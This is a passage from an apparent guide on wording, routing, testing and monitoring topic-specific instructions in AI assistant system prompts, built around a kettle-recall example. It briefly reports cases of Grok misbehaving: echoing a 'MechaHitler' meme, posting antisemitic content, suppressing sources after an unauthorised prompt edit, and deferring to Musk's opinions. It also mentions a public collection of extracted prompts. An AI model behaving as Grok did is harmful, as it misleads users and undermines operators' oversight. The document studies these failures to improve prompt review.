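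But a model can also generalise too far. After reading that a loose lid might scald someone, it might start warning people about teapots. The shop could therefore explain the limit as well as the warning, by saying that most customers don't own a K2. If the model does treat the notice as a sign that the recall matters to the current customer, this explanation should weaken that inference. This is a guess based on the conversational account, and the shop can test it by removing the explanation.

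With all these changes, the notice reads:

> If a customer mentions the K2 kettle, tell them the shop has recalled it because its lid can come loose, and that they should stop using it and can have a refund. Then answer anything else they asked. If a customer asks about using or cleaning a kettle and doesn't name the model, answer the question and add that K2 owners should stop using theirs. Otherwise, answer as usual. Most customers don't own a K2, and the notice would only confuse them.

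The notice is now about five times as long as the original and names the K2 three times instead of once. Words about kettles and faults can slant answers even when no instruction applies, so the longer notice could reduce open mentions but make slant worse. The shop should make one change at a time, measure the hit rate, false alarm rate and slant after each, and drop any change that doesn't help.

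### Capitals and "always"

People who worry that a model will miss an instruction often write something like "IMPORTANT: ALWAYS tell customers about the K2 recall." The word "always" is a problem of meaning as well as tone, because it applies the instruction to every conversation, including those unrelated to the recall.

Capitals don't change an instruction's meaning, but Dillitzer and colleagues found that they draw a model's attention. If emphasis mainly changes how readily the model applies the instruction, as Gupta and Tanwisuth's results on refusals suggest, removing the capitals should reduce leaks but also cause the assistant to miss some K2 owners. The experimental evidence again comes from related tasks.

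According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did, so forceful wording once needed to get a model to use a tool may now make it use the tool too often. The company recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". It also warns that "If in doubt, use [tool]" causes overuse. A shop that wrote "If in doubt, mention the recall" could likewise find the model mentioning the recall too often. However, the advice is about tools rather than subjects, and Anthropic asks readers to recheck any technique that names a specific model before using it on another.

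OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to "avoid unnecessary absolute rules" and notes that older prompts often rely on words such as "ALWAYS", "NEVER", "must" and "only". (GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model.) According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, OpenAI recommends keeping such words for rules with no exceptions, such as security rules and required output fields, and using decision rules for matters of judgement.

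Whether someone who asks about descaling might own the recalled K2 is a matter of judgement, but a customer who says they own one should get the warning every time. The instruction "If a customer says that they own a K2, always tell them to stop using it" is therefore reasonable, because "always" applies only to customers who say they own one.

### Stating a fact instead of giving an order

Sometimes the assistant only needs to know a fact. The system prompt can then state it without adding an instruction, as in "The K2 kettle has been recalled, and owners can get a refund."

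An experiment on a related task supports this. When Zhang and colleagues explicitly asked GPT-4.1 for a warning, it gave more reminders, including some that users didn't need. Stating a fact instead of giving an order should reduce both needed and unneeded reminders.

That is a bad tradeoff for a dangerous kettle, because some owners would ask about descaling and not hear about the recall. Giving the assistant only the fact is enough when omitting it from a reply does little harm. For example, if the shop has changed the colour of the K2's box, the assistant need only mention it when somebody asks.

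### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant text

One general sentence, such as "Ignore any notice that has nothing to do with the customer's question," might replace many scope clauses. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this idea. It took 100 school maths problems and added one irrelevant sentence at a time, such as somebody's shoe size. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, given one worked example, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the altered ones.

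Adding the sentence "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." raised accuracy on the altered problems to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. The model solved 15 out of 100 problems under every variation, up from 6. Performance on ordinary problems barely changed, so the sentence didn't seem to make the model ignore information it needed.

Accuracy was 63.1% when the irrelevant sentences were on the same subject as the problem and 80.7% when they were on a different subject. This fits the idea that a question about another kettle is harder for the assistant than a question about Sunday.

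But in later work, Feng and colleagues added a plain reminder to check whether stored preferences applied, and the results got worse. A general reminder may work when the irrelevant text is a stray detail in a maths problem and fail when it looks like something the model ought to use. A recall notice is more like a stored preference, because the shop put it there for the assistant to act on.

A general sentence also can't specify who the K2 notice is for. Testing one as an addition takes little effort, but the notice still needs its own condition.

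### Paired examples

An operator can give the model a pair of examples that show when an instruction applies and when it doesn't. In one, a customer's K2 kettle smells of burning, and the assistant gives the recall notice. In the other, a customer's toaster smells of burning, and the assistant helps with the toaster without mentioning kettles.

Shi and colleagues provide some experimental support. Their worked example asked how many apples two girls had. When they added a sentence about a third girl's peaches, which the solution ignored, accuracy on the altered problems rose from 72.4% to 76.8%. Combining this example with the instruction to ignore irrelevant information gave 78.1%, hardly better than the instruction alone. With the instruction in place, the model solved 76.0% of the longer altered problems after one ordinary example but 70.6% after four, a drop the researchers attribute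 to overfitting.

These models were doing arithmetic and are long out of date, but current practice also favours examples. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer Claude's format, tone and structure, and recommends varying them so that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns. If every example of when not to apply the instruction in the shop's prompt is about a toaster, the assistant may learn only that the instruction doesn't apply to toasters.

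The content of an example can also reappear in the model's replies. In one example from the Fable 5.1 prompt, a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the model declines to draw Sonic but offers a skateboarding axolotl. When Willison sent the same request, Claude made the same offer in almost the same words. That is unsurprising for an identical request, but he wondered whether the model might now be slightly more likely to bring up axolotls in general. Even if it isn't, the shop's examples carry a risk because they would put burning smells and faulty appliances into every conversation. Plain examples are safer than vivid ones. They should also differ from the pairs in the shop's test, or the prompt will contain the answers.

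### Relevance clauses in published prompts

Companies that publish their system prompts use several kinds of scope clause. In July 2025, xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and picked up a meme about itself as "MechaHitler". The company's fix, which Willison reproduces, begins with the condition "If the query is interested in your own identity, behavior, or preferences", in which case the model must not trust outside sources and should avoid searching. xAI later added "even when asked", presumably because the original was unclear about what to do when a user requested a search.

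Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes several more examples in the consumer app prompt dated 24 July 2026. The prompt provides details of the company's products "in case the person asks". It also has the model mention its cutoff, the date after which its knowledge is unreliable, "only [...] when relevant".

The closest match to the recall notice concerns US export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend two models for part of June. The prompt states what happened and explains that Claude knows of it only from this notice because the events came after its training. It then gives the condition: "If asked, Claude confirms them accurately and matter-of-factly". Otherwise, Claude is to treat the controls like any other current political topic.

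"If asked" is fairly easy to check against a user's message, whereas "when relevant" leaves the whole judgement to the model. The clauses come without leak rates, so they show what these companies chose to write, but not how well it works. OpenAI's April 2026 Codex instruction about goblins and other creatures sets a stricter condition than any of these clauses.

### "Do not mention the K2 unless asked"

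"Do not mention the K2 unless asked" would be the wrong sentence to add to the shop's old notice, because customers don't ask about a recall they haven't heard of. Someone who writes "My K2 is leaking" has asked about a leak, and an assistant that follows the sentence strictly won't warn her about the recall. "If asked" suits the export controls because nobody comes to harm by not hearing about them.

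A prohibition also has to name the subject the model should leave out. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measured how well a model obeys such a prohibition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 2,500 questions that each called for one particular word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The test included only questions for which an automated judge gave the intended word without having seen it.

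Rana first measured how likely the model was to give that word when nothing forbade it. Rana then used the prompt to tell the model not to use the word anywhere in its answer, and collected 16 answers to each question, 40,000 in total.

| Probability of the word without the prohibition | Questions | Answers that used the word despite the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 20% to 40% | 165 | 14.1% |
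| 40% to 60% | 146 | 21.4% |
| 60% to 80% | 282 | 21.9% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 43.9% |

(These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version contained several errors, and Rana reran every experiment, so figures quoted from it may differ.)

The prohibition failed most often with the most likely words, but it also lowered their probability the most, by about 56 percentage points judging by Rana's averages. With the least likely words, it had almost no effect overall because two opposite effects roughly cancelled out. For 942 of the 1,004 questions in the top row, the model's preferred answer avoided the word, and the prohibition had lowered the word's probability by only 2 points on average. For the other 62, it had raised the probability by 41 points.

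Naming the forbidden word made the model more likely to use it in about one question in six overall (27% of the failures and 13% of the successes). Rana concludes that naming a word can prompt the model to use it, but that most failures are better explained by a prohibition that never takes full effect. Attention to the forbidden word doesn't explain the failures, since the model paid more attention to that word than to "Do not" about as often when it obeyed as when it didn't. Rana suggests forbidding a category ("Do not mention any cities") or describing the answer wanted, but hasn't tested either.

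In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when other text follows a prohibition. They built 5,000 prompts from a template. One example is a request for a piece about farm animals, followed by a ban on mentioning sheep and then a remark about cows and pigs. The text after the prohibition ranged from nothing to 1,024 tokens. They then measured how likely each of nine open models was to write the forbidden word immediately after this text.

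In most of the models, the word was much more likely soon after the prohibition than after the longest texts. In every model except GPT-OSS-20B, the effect had fallen to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the texts. These results don't fit well with the paper's abstract, which describes the effect as growing with longer text. Text on a related subject generally produced a stronger effect than text that repeated what came before.

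This is weaker evidence against prohibitions than it sounds. Mann and colleagues mainly compared a recent prohibition with the same prohibition earlier in the text, so they can't separate the effect of forbidding "sheep" from the effect of the model having just read "sheep". Niu and colleagues found that even a random word becomes more likely after a model reads it. Mann and colleagues also measured probabilities rather than written answers, and some of the models they tested were very old. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the more recent models, showed little or no effect, which they think may be due to its training or design.

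The shop's recall notice already names the K2, so most of the harm from naming it is done, and a prohibition adds just one more mention. The case against naming a subject is stronger when the prompt would not otherwise mention it, and then the simplest course is to leave it out.

A prohibition is still the best choice in some situations:

- **No other instruction covers the case.** If the shop is still investigating the K2, its lawyers may want "Do not speculate about what caused the fault." There is no obvious way to describe the right behaviour without saying what to avoid.
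- **The model often brings up the subject unprompted.** Rana's results suggest that a prohibition does most when the forbidden word is likely, although it will still fail fairly often. OpenAI was in this position with its models' trained habit of mentioning goblins.
- **Software can check the reply.** Rana recommends combining prohibitions with a filter on the finished answer when a failure would be serious. A filter can find an exact word reliably, but not a theme.

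Even a prohibition that works may affect the rest of the answer. Holtzman and West's models avoided a forbidden theme so thoroughly that the avoidance usually revealed it. An assistant that obeys an instruction never to say "K2" may also steer customers away from good kettles.

### When the condition is too narrow

Every rewrite that limits when the assistant gives the notice risks missing somebody who needs it. Suppose 1,000 customers write in about a K2. Of these, 600 name the model, 250 write only "my kettle", and 150 write something like "the thing I bought in March". An assistant that perfectly follows "If a customer mentions the K2" will warn only the 600 who name the model.

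The shop's tests may not reveal this if every on-topic query contains "K2", because the measured hit rate will be close to 100% while 400 owners hear nothing. The list also needs queries from people who describe the kettle badly, or who describe only the damage it did to their kitchen.

If the shop extended the clause about unnamed kettles to cover faults as well as use and cleaning, the number of owners warned would rise to as many as 850. The clause would also add a sentence about the K2 to replies for people with other kettles. If 2,000 of them write "my kettle", that makes eight unneeded sentences for each extra K2 owner warned. In the earlier example, more forceful wording produced about 149 unwanted notices per extra owner. The numbers are invented, but a broader condition can direct the extra notices to people who at least own a kettle, whereas more forceful wording spreads them over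 everyone.

For the remaining 150, the prompt can tell the assistant to ask: "If a customer reports a fault in something they don't name, ask what it is." The customer then has to send one more message. Anthropic's medicine block likewise tells Claude to ask for a child's age and weight if the person has given neither, but its main condition is still narrow. A parent who asks for the right dose for "someone who weighs 12 kilos" hasn't explicitly said that the medicine is for a child, so a model that follows the wording exactly would treat the question as one about an adult. Anthropic presumably accepted some risk of this so that adults asking about their own medicine would get a normal answer.

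Any condition based on what customers write will miss a K2 owner who asks only about Sunday opening hours. The shop could look her up in its sales records and email her. If it has no records and the kettle starts fires, it may have to warn every customer through the assistant, and the notice should then include an instruction to give the opening hours too.

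## Supplying an instruction only when it is needed

However well the shop words the K2 notice, it is still in the assistant's input when a customer asks about Sunday. The alternative is routing, in which the shop leaves the notice out of the standing system prompt and adds it only to conversations that a separate check has found relevant. An assistant that hasn't received the notice can't repeat it, and the notice's words can't slant a list of wedding presents. (Routing does nothing about a habit from training, such as the goblins.)

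We found no study that compares routing with a scope clause for an operator's instruction about one subject. But several companies document how their systems supply instructions on demand, and researchers have measured something similar in assistants that look up stored facts about a user.

### Four designs

The simplest design puts a classifier in front of the assistant:

1. The customer sends a message.
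2. The shop's software passes it to the classifier, along with the last few messages. The classifier can be a text search for "K2", a small trained model, or a language model that answers one yes-or-no question.
3. If the classifier finds a match, the software adds the notice to the system prompt.
4. The assistant replies, with or without the notice in its input.

A shop with forty notices might prefer retrieval to forty classifiers. The software converts each notice and each customer's message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the notices whose embeddings are closest to the message's and adds them to the prompt. The shop doesn't have to write a rule for each notice, but a question about another make of kettle will also be close to the K2 notice. The rule-lookup system in *Beyond Similarity* uses a separate judge to catch such near-matches.

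In a third design, the assistant opens an instruction file when it needs one. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes this design for Claude Code, its coding agent. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions, with a short description at the top. The agent's system prompt initially contains the name and description of every installed skill, and the agent reads the full file only if it judges the skill relevant to the task. Agents built with CrewAI, a software framework, also load the descriptions before the full instructions. On Solace's platform, the agent calls a function named load_skill, and the software then inserts the instructions into the prompt.

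According to Solace, each skill's name and description add about 100 tokens to every conversation. The shop's original K2 notice is about 20 tokens long, so a skill description of that length could put more text about kettles into every conversation than the notice did. The shop could avoid this by calling the file "product notices" and leaving kettles out of the description. Files make more sense for long instructions, such as a returns procedure with a dozen steps.

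In the last design, the shop keeps its notices in a table and gives the assistant a function that takes a product's name and returns any notice about it. The prompt has to describe the function, but the description needn't mention kettles. If the assistant looks up a toaster unnecessarily, the function returns nothing and the customer sees nothing odd. But the assistant has no name to look up if a customer writes only "the thing I bought in March".

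### Who decides what is relevant

Routing moves the decision about relevance from the assistant's reply to an earlier step, where a classifier, a similarity score or the assistant itself can still be wrong. With instruction files, the assistant decides from the description alone. Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions*, a guide to the open standard that Claude Code follows, warns that a vague description makes an agent miss relevant tasks and a broad one makes it load the skill for irrelevant tasks. Missing relevant tasks lowers the hit rate, and loading the skill for irrelevant ones raises the false alarm rate.

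The guide recommends "pushy" descriptions that list cases where users don't name the subject. With such a description, the assistant would open the K2 file for more owners who write only "my kettle", but also for more people with other kettles. A description can also exclude cases. For example, Qt, which makes software for building user interfaces, has a skill for its QML language that loads when someone is writing or fixing QML code, but not when they only want a concept explained.

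Agents may also fail to open a relevant file. According to Agent Skills, they typically consult skills only for tasks they can't handle alone, so a simple request may not trigger a skill even when the description matches perfectly. For example, "Can I return my K2?" is a simple request, so an assistant that already has the shop's returns policy might answer from that and never open the recall file.

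Agent Skills suggests testing a description on about 20 queries, running each three times. Roughly half should trigger the skill, and the rest should be near-misses that share words with the skill but shouldn't trigger it. The skill's author revises the description using about 60% of the queries and checks it on the rest, which guards against wording that works only for the phrasings the author has seen.

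This is a sensible way to improve a description, but the shop would still need to test thousands of different off-topic queries to show that false matches are rare. With the suggested pass mark of 50%, an off-topic query passes even if it triggers the skill in one run out of three.

Routing makes the relevance decision easier to inspect. Qt notes that skills load silently, but that in Claude Code the transcript contains a call with the skill's name. If a K2 owner gets no warning, a shop that logs these calls can tell whether the assistant never opened the file or opened it and ignored it.

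### Personal memory as a parallel

The best measurements of text supplied on demand come from assistants with personal memory, which add stored facts about a user to the model's input. These facts aren't instructions from an operator, so the error rates can't be carried over to a recall notice. But in both cases, one component selects the text and the model then uses or ignores it.

*OP-Bench*, from January 2026, tests six models without memory and with each of four kinds of memory. Its 1,700 test items come from long dialogues and concern 20 users. In 318 items, the question is unrelated to the user's interests, and in another 100 it only seems related. The remaining items test for repetitive answers and for excessive agreement with the user. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%, depending on the model and the memory system.

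The unrelated and near-match questions come closest to testing for over-application. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores on them. A score of 100 means that a judge found no unnecessary use of personal information.

| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Near-matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Basic retrieval | 78 | 59 |
| Mem0 | 48 | 46 |
| MEMOS | 43 | 37 |
| MemU | 38 | 37 |

The top row supports the basic case for routing, since a model can't misuse facts it hasn't received. The other rows show the results of poor selection. The memory systems retrieved entries even for unrelated questions, although most of those entries had little similarity to the questions. The researchers think the systems do this to avoid missing anything useful. A shop that uses retrieval should therefore make sure that the retrieval step can return nothing.

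A minimum similarity score would help with the question about Sunday, but less with questions about other kettles. The memories that MemU retrieved for the near-match questions had an average similarity of about 80%. The models also gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length.

The researchers tried five remedies, applied after memories were retrieved and before the model replied. In some, the model judged whether each memory was relevant, and in others, the memories were condensed. The more effective remedies raised the *OP-Bench* score by up to 20%, but often lowered performance on a separate test of useful memory, by as much as 8.5%. Those that didn't lower performance on that test raised the *OP-Bench* score by at most 6.7%. All the questions were single messages, so the results don't cover conversations that change subject.

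The three levels in Feng and colleagues' benchmark, also from January 2026, fit the kettle example well. The assistant should *ignore* the recall when asked about Sunday opening hours. If someone asks how to descale a kettle without naming the model, the recall should *support* the answer, adding a sentence about the K2 to the usual advice. If a K2 smells of burning, the recall should *dominate* the answer. The researchers generated 8,255 pairs of preferences and queries, and people checked the 953 in the final test set. The table shows how often each method chose the right level for a single preference.

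| Method | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Similarity score alone | 30% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1, told to check relevance | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 with the researchers' remedy | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-5, told to check relevance | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| GPT-5 with the researchers' remedy | 50% | 84% | 94% |

The similarity score was right 36% of the time overall, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing. This result comes from a single widely used embedding model, and a better one might score higher, but it is a strong reason not to route by similarity alone. The remedy, which reasons from how the user worded the query, helped most with irrelevant preferences. It made GPT-4.1 slightly worse at recognising preferences that should dominate, and took about twice as many model calls.

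Ignoring several preferences at once was much harder. When three to eight irrelevant preferences were present, people ignored all of them 75% of the time. The best of the four models did so 12% of the time, and GPT-5 never did. Feng and colleagues also report that more capable models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. This fits the results for the three larger models they tested, but the smallest model did worst in the test with a single preference.

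The three levels suggest a better router for the shop. When a customer asks about an unnamed kettle, it could add a single sentence instead of the full notice or nothing.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests much longer histories. Its 200 synthetic users, built from more than a million anonymised social media events, have histories averaging about 400,000 tokens. Some tasks test restraint, such as answering a general question without bringing in the user's interests, or not mentioning a private event like a divorce. The models received either the whole history or a short profile they had written from it. In a third condition, tested only with GPT-5.5, Mem0 retrieved a few facts for each question.

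The profile had opposite effects on two models. GPT-5.5's average score on three restraint tasks fell from 75.4% with the whole history to 71.0% with the profile, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 57.0% to 69.9%. (These figures come from the paper's main discussion. Its table of follow-up experiments gives Gemini 59.5% and 69.3%.)

The Mem0 result is more worrying for routing. On general questions that needed no personal information, GPT-5.5 scored 85.2% with the whole history but only 74.9% with the facts Mem0 had picked out. A fact may look more relevant when it is one of a few selected for the conversation, or it may be easier to use than when it is among 400,000 tokens. Either way, if a router adds the K2 notice by mistake, the assistant could be more likely to mention the recall than if the notice had always been in the prompt.

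Jiang and colleagues did not test a dedicated remedy, but they did try removing and adding text. Removing sensitive events from the full history improved restraint by 5.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.0 for Gemini. Adding 40 sensitive posts to the profile reduced restraint by 2.5 and 5.5 points, respectively, while adding 40 ordinary posts changed it by less than one point. Leaving text out therefore helped modestly, and the subject of the text mattered more than the amount.

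### Combining the router's errors with the assistant's

Suppose the shop puts a classifier in front of an assistant that uses wording A from the earlier example. Wording A has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2%. The classifier adds the notice to 96% of the conversations that need it and, by mistake, to 3% of the others. If 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are on-topic, the classifier adds the notice to 960 of them and to 2,970 of the other 99,000.

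If the classifier's errors are unrelated to the assistant's, the shop can multiply the rates:

combined hit rate = 0.96 × 0.95 = 91.2%

combined false alarm rate = 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.06%

Unwanted mentions fall from 1,980 to about 59, and only 38 fewer K2 customers get the warning. But the errors are unlikely to be unrelated. The 2,970 false matches will mostly be about other kettles, refunds and burning smells, which are also the queries that the assistant tends to get wrong. Suppose that it mentions the recall in 30% of them, and that it would have failed to warn half of the 40 customers the classifier misses anyway. The result is much less impressive:

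| | Notice always present | Router, unrelated errors | Router, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 customers warned | 950 | 912 | 930 |
| Unwanted mentions | 1,980 | 59 | 891 |
| Hit rate | 95% | 91.2% | 93% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 0.06% | 0.9% |
| d′ | 3.70 | 4.59 | 3.84 |
| c | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.44 |

A router improves d′ only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the assistant. When their errors overlap, d′ hardly improves, and the router mainly makes the system less likely to mention the recall at all, which the shop might have achieved more simply by toning down the wording. The shop therefore has to run its test queries through the whole system rather than measure the two parts separately and multiply the results.

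The best way to get different mistakes is to give the router different information. If customers log in, the shop's software can check whether their past orders include a K2. This would identify the owner who asks only about Sunday and keep the notice away from people who bought a different kettle, whatever words they use. The router would still need the message-based check for a customer who received her K2 as a present.

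Even the router with overlapping errors keeps the notice out of 96,030 off-topic conversations, so the words about faults and refunds can't slant those answers. It also limits unwanted mentions to at most 2,970, however forceful the wording. If the errors are unrelated, using the more emphatic wording B with the router would produce about 238 unwanted mentions and warn roughly 950 K2 customers, as many as wording A warns without a router.

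### After the first match

Routing helps less once a conversation has matched. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, the content of a loaded skill "stays in context across turns". If the shop's assistant works the same way and a customer asks about her K2 and then about Sunday, the notice will still be in context when the assistant answers the second question.

False matches also accumulate. If a router checks every message, wrongly matches 3% of them and never removes the notice, about 26% of ten-message conversations unrelated to the K2 will contain the notice by the end (1 − 0.97¹⁰, if the errors are independent). The router's false match rate for single messages would therefore greatly understate the share of unrelated conversations that receive the notice.

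A shop that uses a classifier can avoid this by running it before each reply, since the shop's software usually sends the whole input every time. But if the classifier reads only the latest message, the software will remove the notice when a K2 owner asks, "How do I send it back?" The classifier needs the earlier messages too, or the software could keep the notice for two or three messages after a match. Even after the notice is removed, what the assistant has already written about the recall can still influence later answers. Changing the system prompt partway through a conversation also prevents the supplier's servers from reusing their cached copy of it.

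Claude Code has two settings that address the same problem. One runs a skill in a separate context, so its instructions can stay out of the main conversation. The other prevents the agent from loading a skill unless the user asks for it by name. The shop's equivalent of the second setting would be a "Check for recalls" button, which would cause no false matches but would miss every owner who didn't think to press it.

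### When routing is worth the trouble

An extra check takes time. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 took 22.2 seconds per query with facts retrieved by Mem0 and 22.4 seconds with the full history, so retrieval caused no overall delay. But the full histories were enormous, and reading less text may have offset the retrieval time. The shop would save almost no time by leaving out two sentences. When GPT-5.5 had to search the files itself, it took 48.0 seconds. Searching for "K2" takes no noticeable time, but calling a second language model or having the assistant open a file adds at least one step before the customer gets an answer.

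Routing also gives the shop more to maintain. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* warns that a skill that worked well last month may behave differently as models change, and recommends rerunning its tests after a model update. Stored text can also go out of date. When Jiang and colleagues asked questions after a user's short-term interest had ended, GPT-5.5 with Mem0 still relied on the old interest in 51.4% of cases, compared with 25.7% when it used its own written profile. A K2 notice will keep matching questions about kettles after the recall ends, so it needs an expiry date.

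For one short notice, a line with a scope clause is usually enough. It adds little to the prompt, and the shop has only one set of errors to measure. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its advice for Claude Code, recommending a skill when part of the permanent instructions "has grown into a procedure rather than a fact".

Routing becomes more attractive as the number of notices grows. If each of forty notices independently has a 0.1% chance of wrongly appearing in an unrelated conversation, about 3.9% of such conversations will contain at least one. Routing is also worth considering when an instruction is long, when its subject noticeably slants other answers, or when the shop can identify the right customers better from its records than from their messages.

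If the kettle is dangerous, the shop has a reason to keep the line in the prompt, because otherwise the assistant can't warn anyone the router misses. The shop can keep a short permanent instruction to tell K2 owners to stop using the kettle, and have the router load the refund procedure only when somebody needs it.

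## Reviewing, releasing and monitoring a prompt change

After the shop rewords the K2 notice, and perhaps puts a router in front of it, it still has to release the notice safely. A colleague should review the new version, the shop should rerun the off-topic test, and a small share of customers should get the new version first. The shop also needs a way to detect when the notice leaks into unrelated conversations, a rule for withdrawing it, and an end date. We found no study that tests this procedure on a topic-specific instruction, so the case for it is based on reasoning and on xAI's record with Grok.

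### A second reader

In February 2025, Grok briefly refused to use sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, users found the reason in the system prompt, which xAI left open to them. A new line told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and that xAI reverted the change once people pointed it out. (The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, dates this to February 2024, but Nolan's article appeared on 24 February 2025.)

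Grok followed the instruction as written, so this wasn't over-application. The failure was that one person could write and release an instruction alone. A second reader who asked when the instruction should not apply would probably have thought of a user asking who spreads misinformation.

The shop can turn that question into a short exercise. The notice's author marks twenty customer messages, including several borderline ones, as on-topic or off-topic. A colleague then marks the same messages after reading the notice without the author's explanation, since the model won't have it either. If they disagree about "The thing I bought in March smells of burning", either the wording is unclear or the shop hasn't decided what it wants. The shop should save the author's marks with the change so that anyone who later investigates a leak knows what the author intended.

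The software that deploys the prompt should also block any change that only one person has approved, because a rule that people can skip is not enough. xAI said that someone made another unauthorised change in May 2025, three months after the first.

### Testing and a partial release

The off-topic test should run before every change to the prompt, including changes to other lines, because two lines can together cause a leak that neither causes alone. Small corrections need testing too. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, cite evidence that even typing errors in a system prompt detectably shift a model's answers, although they doubt that such shifts affect its stance on important issues. Most of the test queries should stay the same between runs so that the results are comparable. The shop can replace the rest with recent customer messages to keep people from gradually writing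 prompts that suit the test.

A prompt can pass its tests and still cause problems after release, as Anthropic found when it had to withdraw its limit on the length of Claude's replies. The shop should therefore use the new prompt in a random tenth of conversations and the old prompt in the rest. Both should run on the same days, because a news report about kettles catching fire would raise the number of K2 mentions under either prompt. Each conversation should use the same prompt throughout.

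### An alarm threshold for the kettle line

During the trial, the shop's software counts conversations in which the assistant writes "K2" or "recalled" although the customer has written neither "K2" nor "kettle". Not all of these are leaks, since a customer who describes a burning smell from "the thing I bought in March" may well need the warning. The shop therefore can't require a count of zero.

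Suppose the shop accepts a rate of 0.2%, with half of that for leaks and half for customers who should hear about the recall without having named the kettle. If the trial covers 500 conversations a day without the key terms, the average count will be 1 a day. The probability of seeing exactly k in a day is approximately

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

where λ is the average daily count. With λ = 1, a count of 5 or more has a probability of about 0.37% on any one day. Over a two-week trial, the probability that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0037)¹⁴, or about 5%. If the new notice has a serious fault and the rate is really 2%, λ is 10, and the count will reach 5 on the first day with a probability of 97%.

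| Withdraw at a daily count of | Needless withdrawal within two weeks (rate 0.2%) | Withdrawal within two weeks (rate 0.6%) | Withdrawal on the first day (rate 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | nearly 100% | 99% |
| 5 | 5% | 94% | 97% |
| 6 | 1% | 71% | 93% |

A threshold of 5 is reasonable here. Lowering it to 4 would catch small leaks sooner, but the shop would needlessly withdraw about a quarter of its good notices.

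The calculation has to cover the whole trial because each check is another chance for a false alarm. A shop whose threshold carried a 5% risk of a false alarm each day would have a 51% risk of at least one needless withdrawal in two weeks. Kröger and Barkett raise the same problem for anyone who repeatedly checks a chatbot from outside.

In nearly half of all trials, a daily limit would miss a leak that only doubles the rate to 0.4%. The shop can add a limit on the two-week total. At the accepted rate, this total averages 14 and has less than a 1% chance of reaching 24. At double the rate, the chance of reaching 24 is 80%.

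The threshold also has to change with the traffic. After full release, the shop would have 5,000 such conversations a day and an average daily count of 10, so the count would exceed a limit of 5 almost daily even if nothing were wrong. With a limit of 22, there is about a 6% risk of withdrawing the change needlessly over 90 days and a 95% chance of catching a tripled rate on the first day.

To withdraw the change, the shop should restore the previous prompt, not just delete the notice, so that K2 owners still hear about the recall. For the same reason, it should separately count customers who name the K2 and don't get the warning, and set a limit for that count. Neither count detects slant, so the shop should also repeat its blind comparison of replies to open requests.

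### An expiry date

Instructions about a single event tend to stay in the system prompt after the event is over, so each topic-specific instruction should have an end date and a named person who decides whether to renew it. Software can remove a notice about a new colour for the K2's box on its end date. But people may keep using a recalled kettle for years, so the end date of a safety warning should prompt the named person to review it rather than have software remove it.

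Removing a line is also a prompt change and needs the same test. Old copies of the line should be deleted too, because in July 2025 an update to other code put outdated instructions back into Grok's input. A dated history of the prompt makes this easier to check. Anthropic publishes one for its Claude chat prompts that goes back to July 2024. Willison had a coding agent split it into separate files so that readers could browse the changes between versions.

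### What became of xAI's promises

After the May 2025 incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor the bot around the clock. It put the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) records xAI's promise to update them regularly.

The published files soon turned out to be incomplete. xAI had blamed Grok's antisemitic posts in July partly on a line about offending people who are politically correct. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts, so nobody reading them could have caught it. He called the company's manual updates inadequate and suggested that the files update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

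xAI did publish some later corrections. On learning that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own, the company added a line calling for "independent analysis" and shared the change on GitHub, as Willison (2025) reports. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute still credited xAI with regular releases, which covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and two other uses.

The releases then appear to have stopped. A copy of xAI's GitHub page from September 2026 shows that the prompts were last updated on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated other projects as recently as 10 September. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the same files, also listed the last change as six months old at the end of May 2026, though its summary still described the files as actively updated.

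So the public files are almost ten months behind the company's other work, and xAI has probably changed Grok's prompts in that time. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection of prompts extracted from chatbots, includes some for Grok 4.2, a later version than any the Future of Life Institute listed. The collection isn't official, so it can't prove what xAI deployed. But the published prompts didn't match the deployed one in July 2025, and by late 2026 there was no good reason to assume that they matched.

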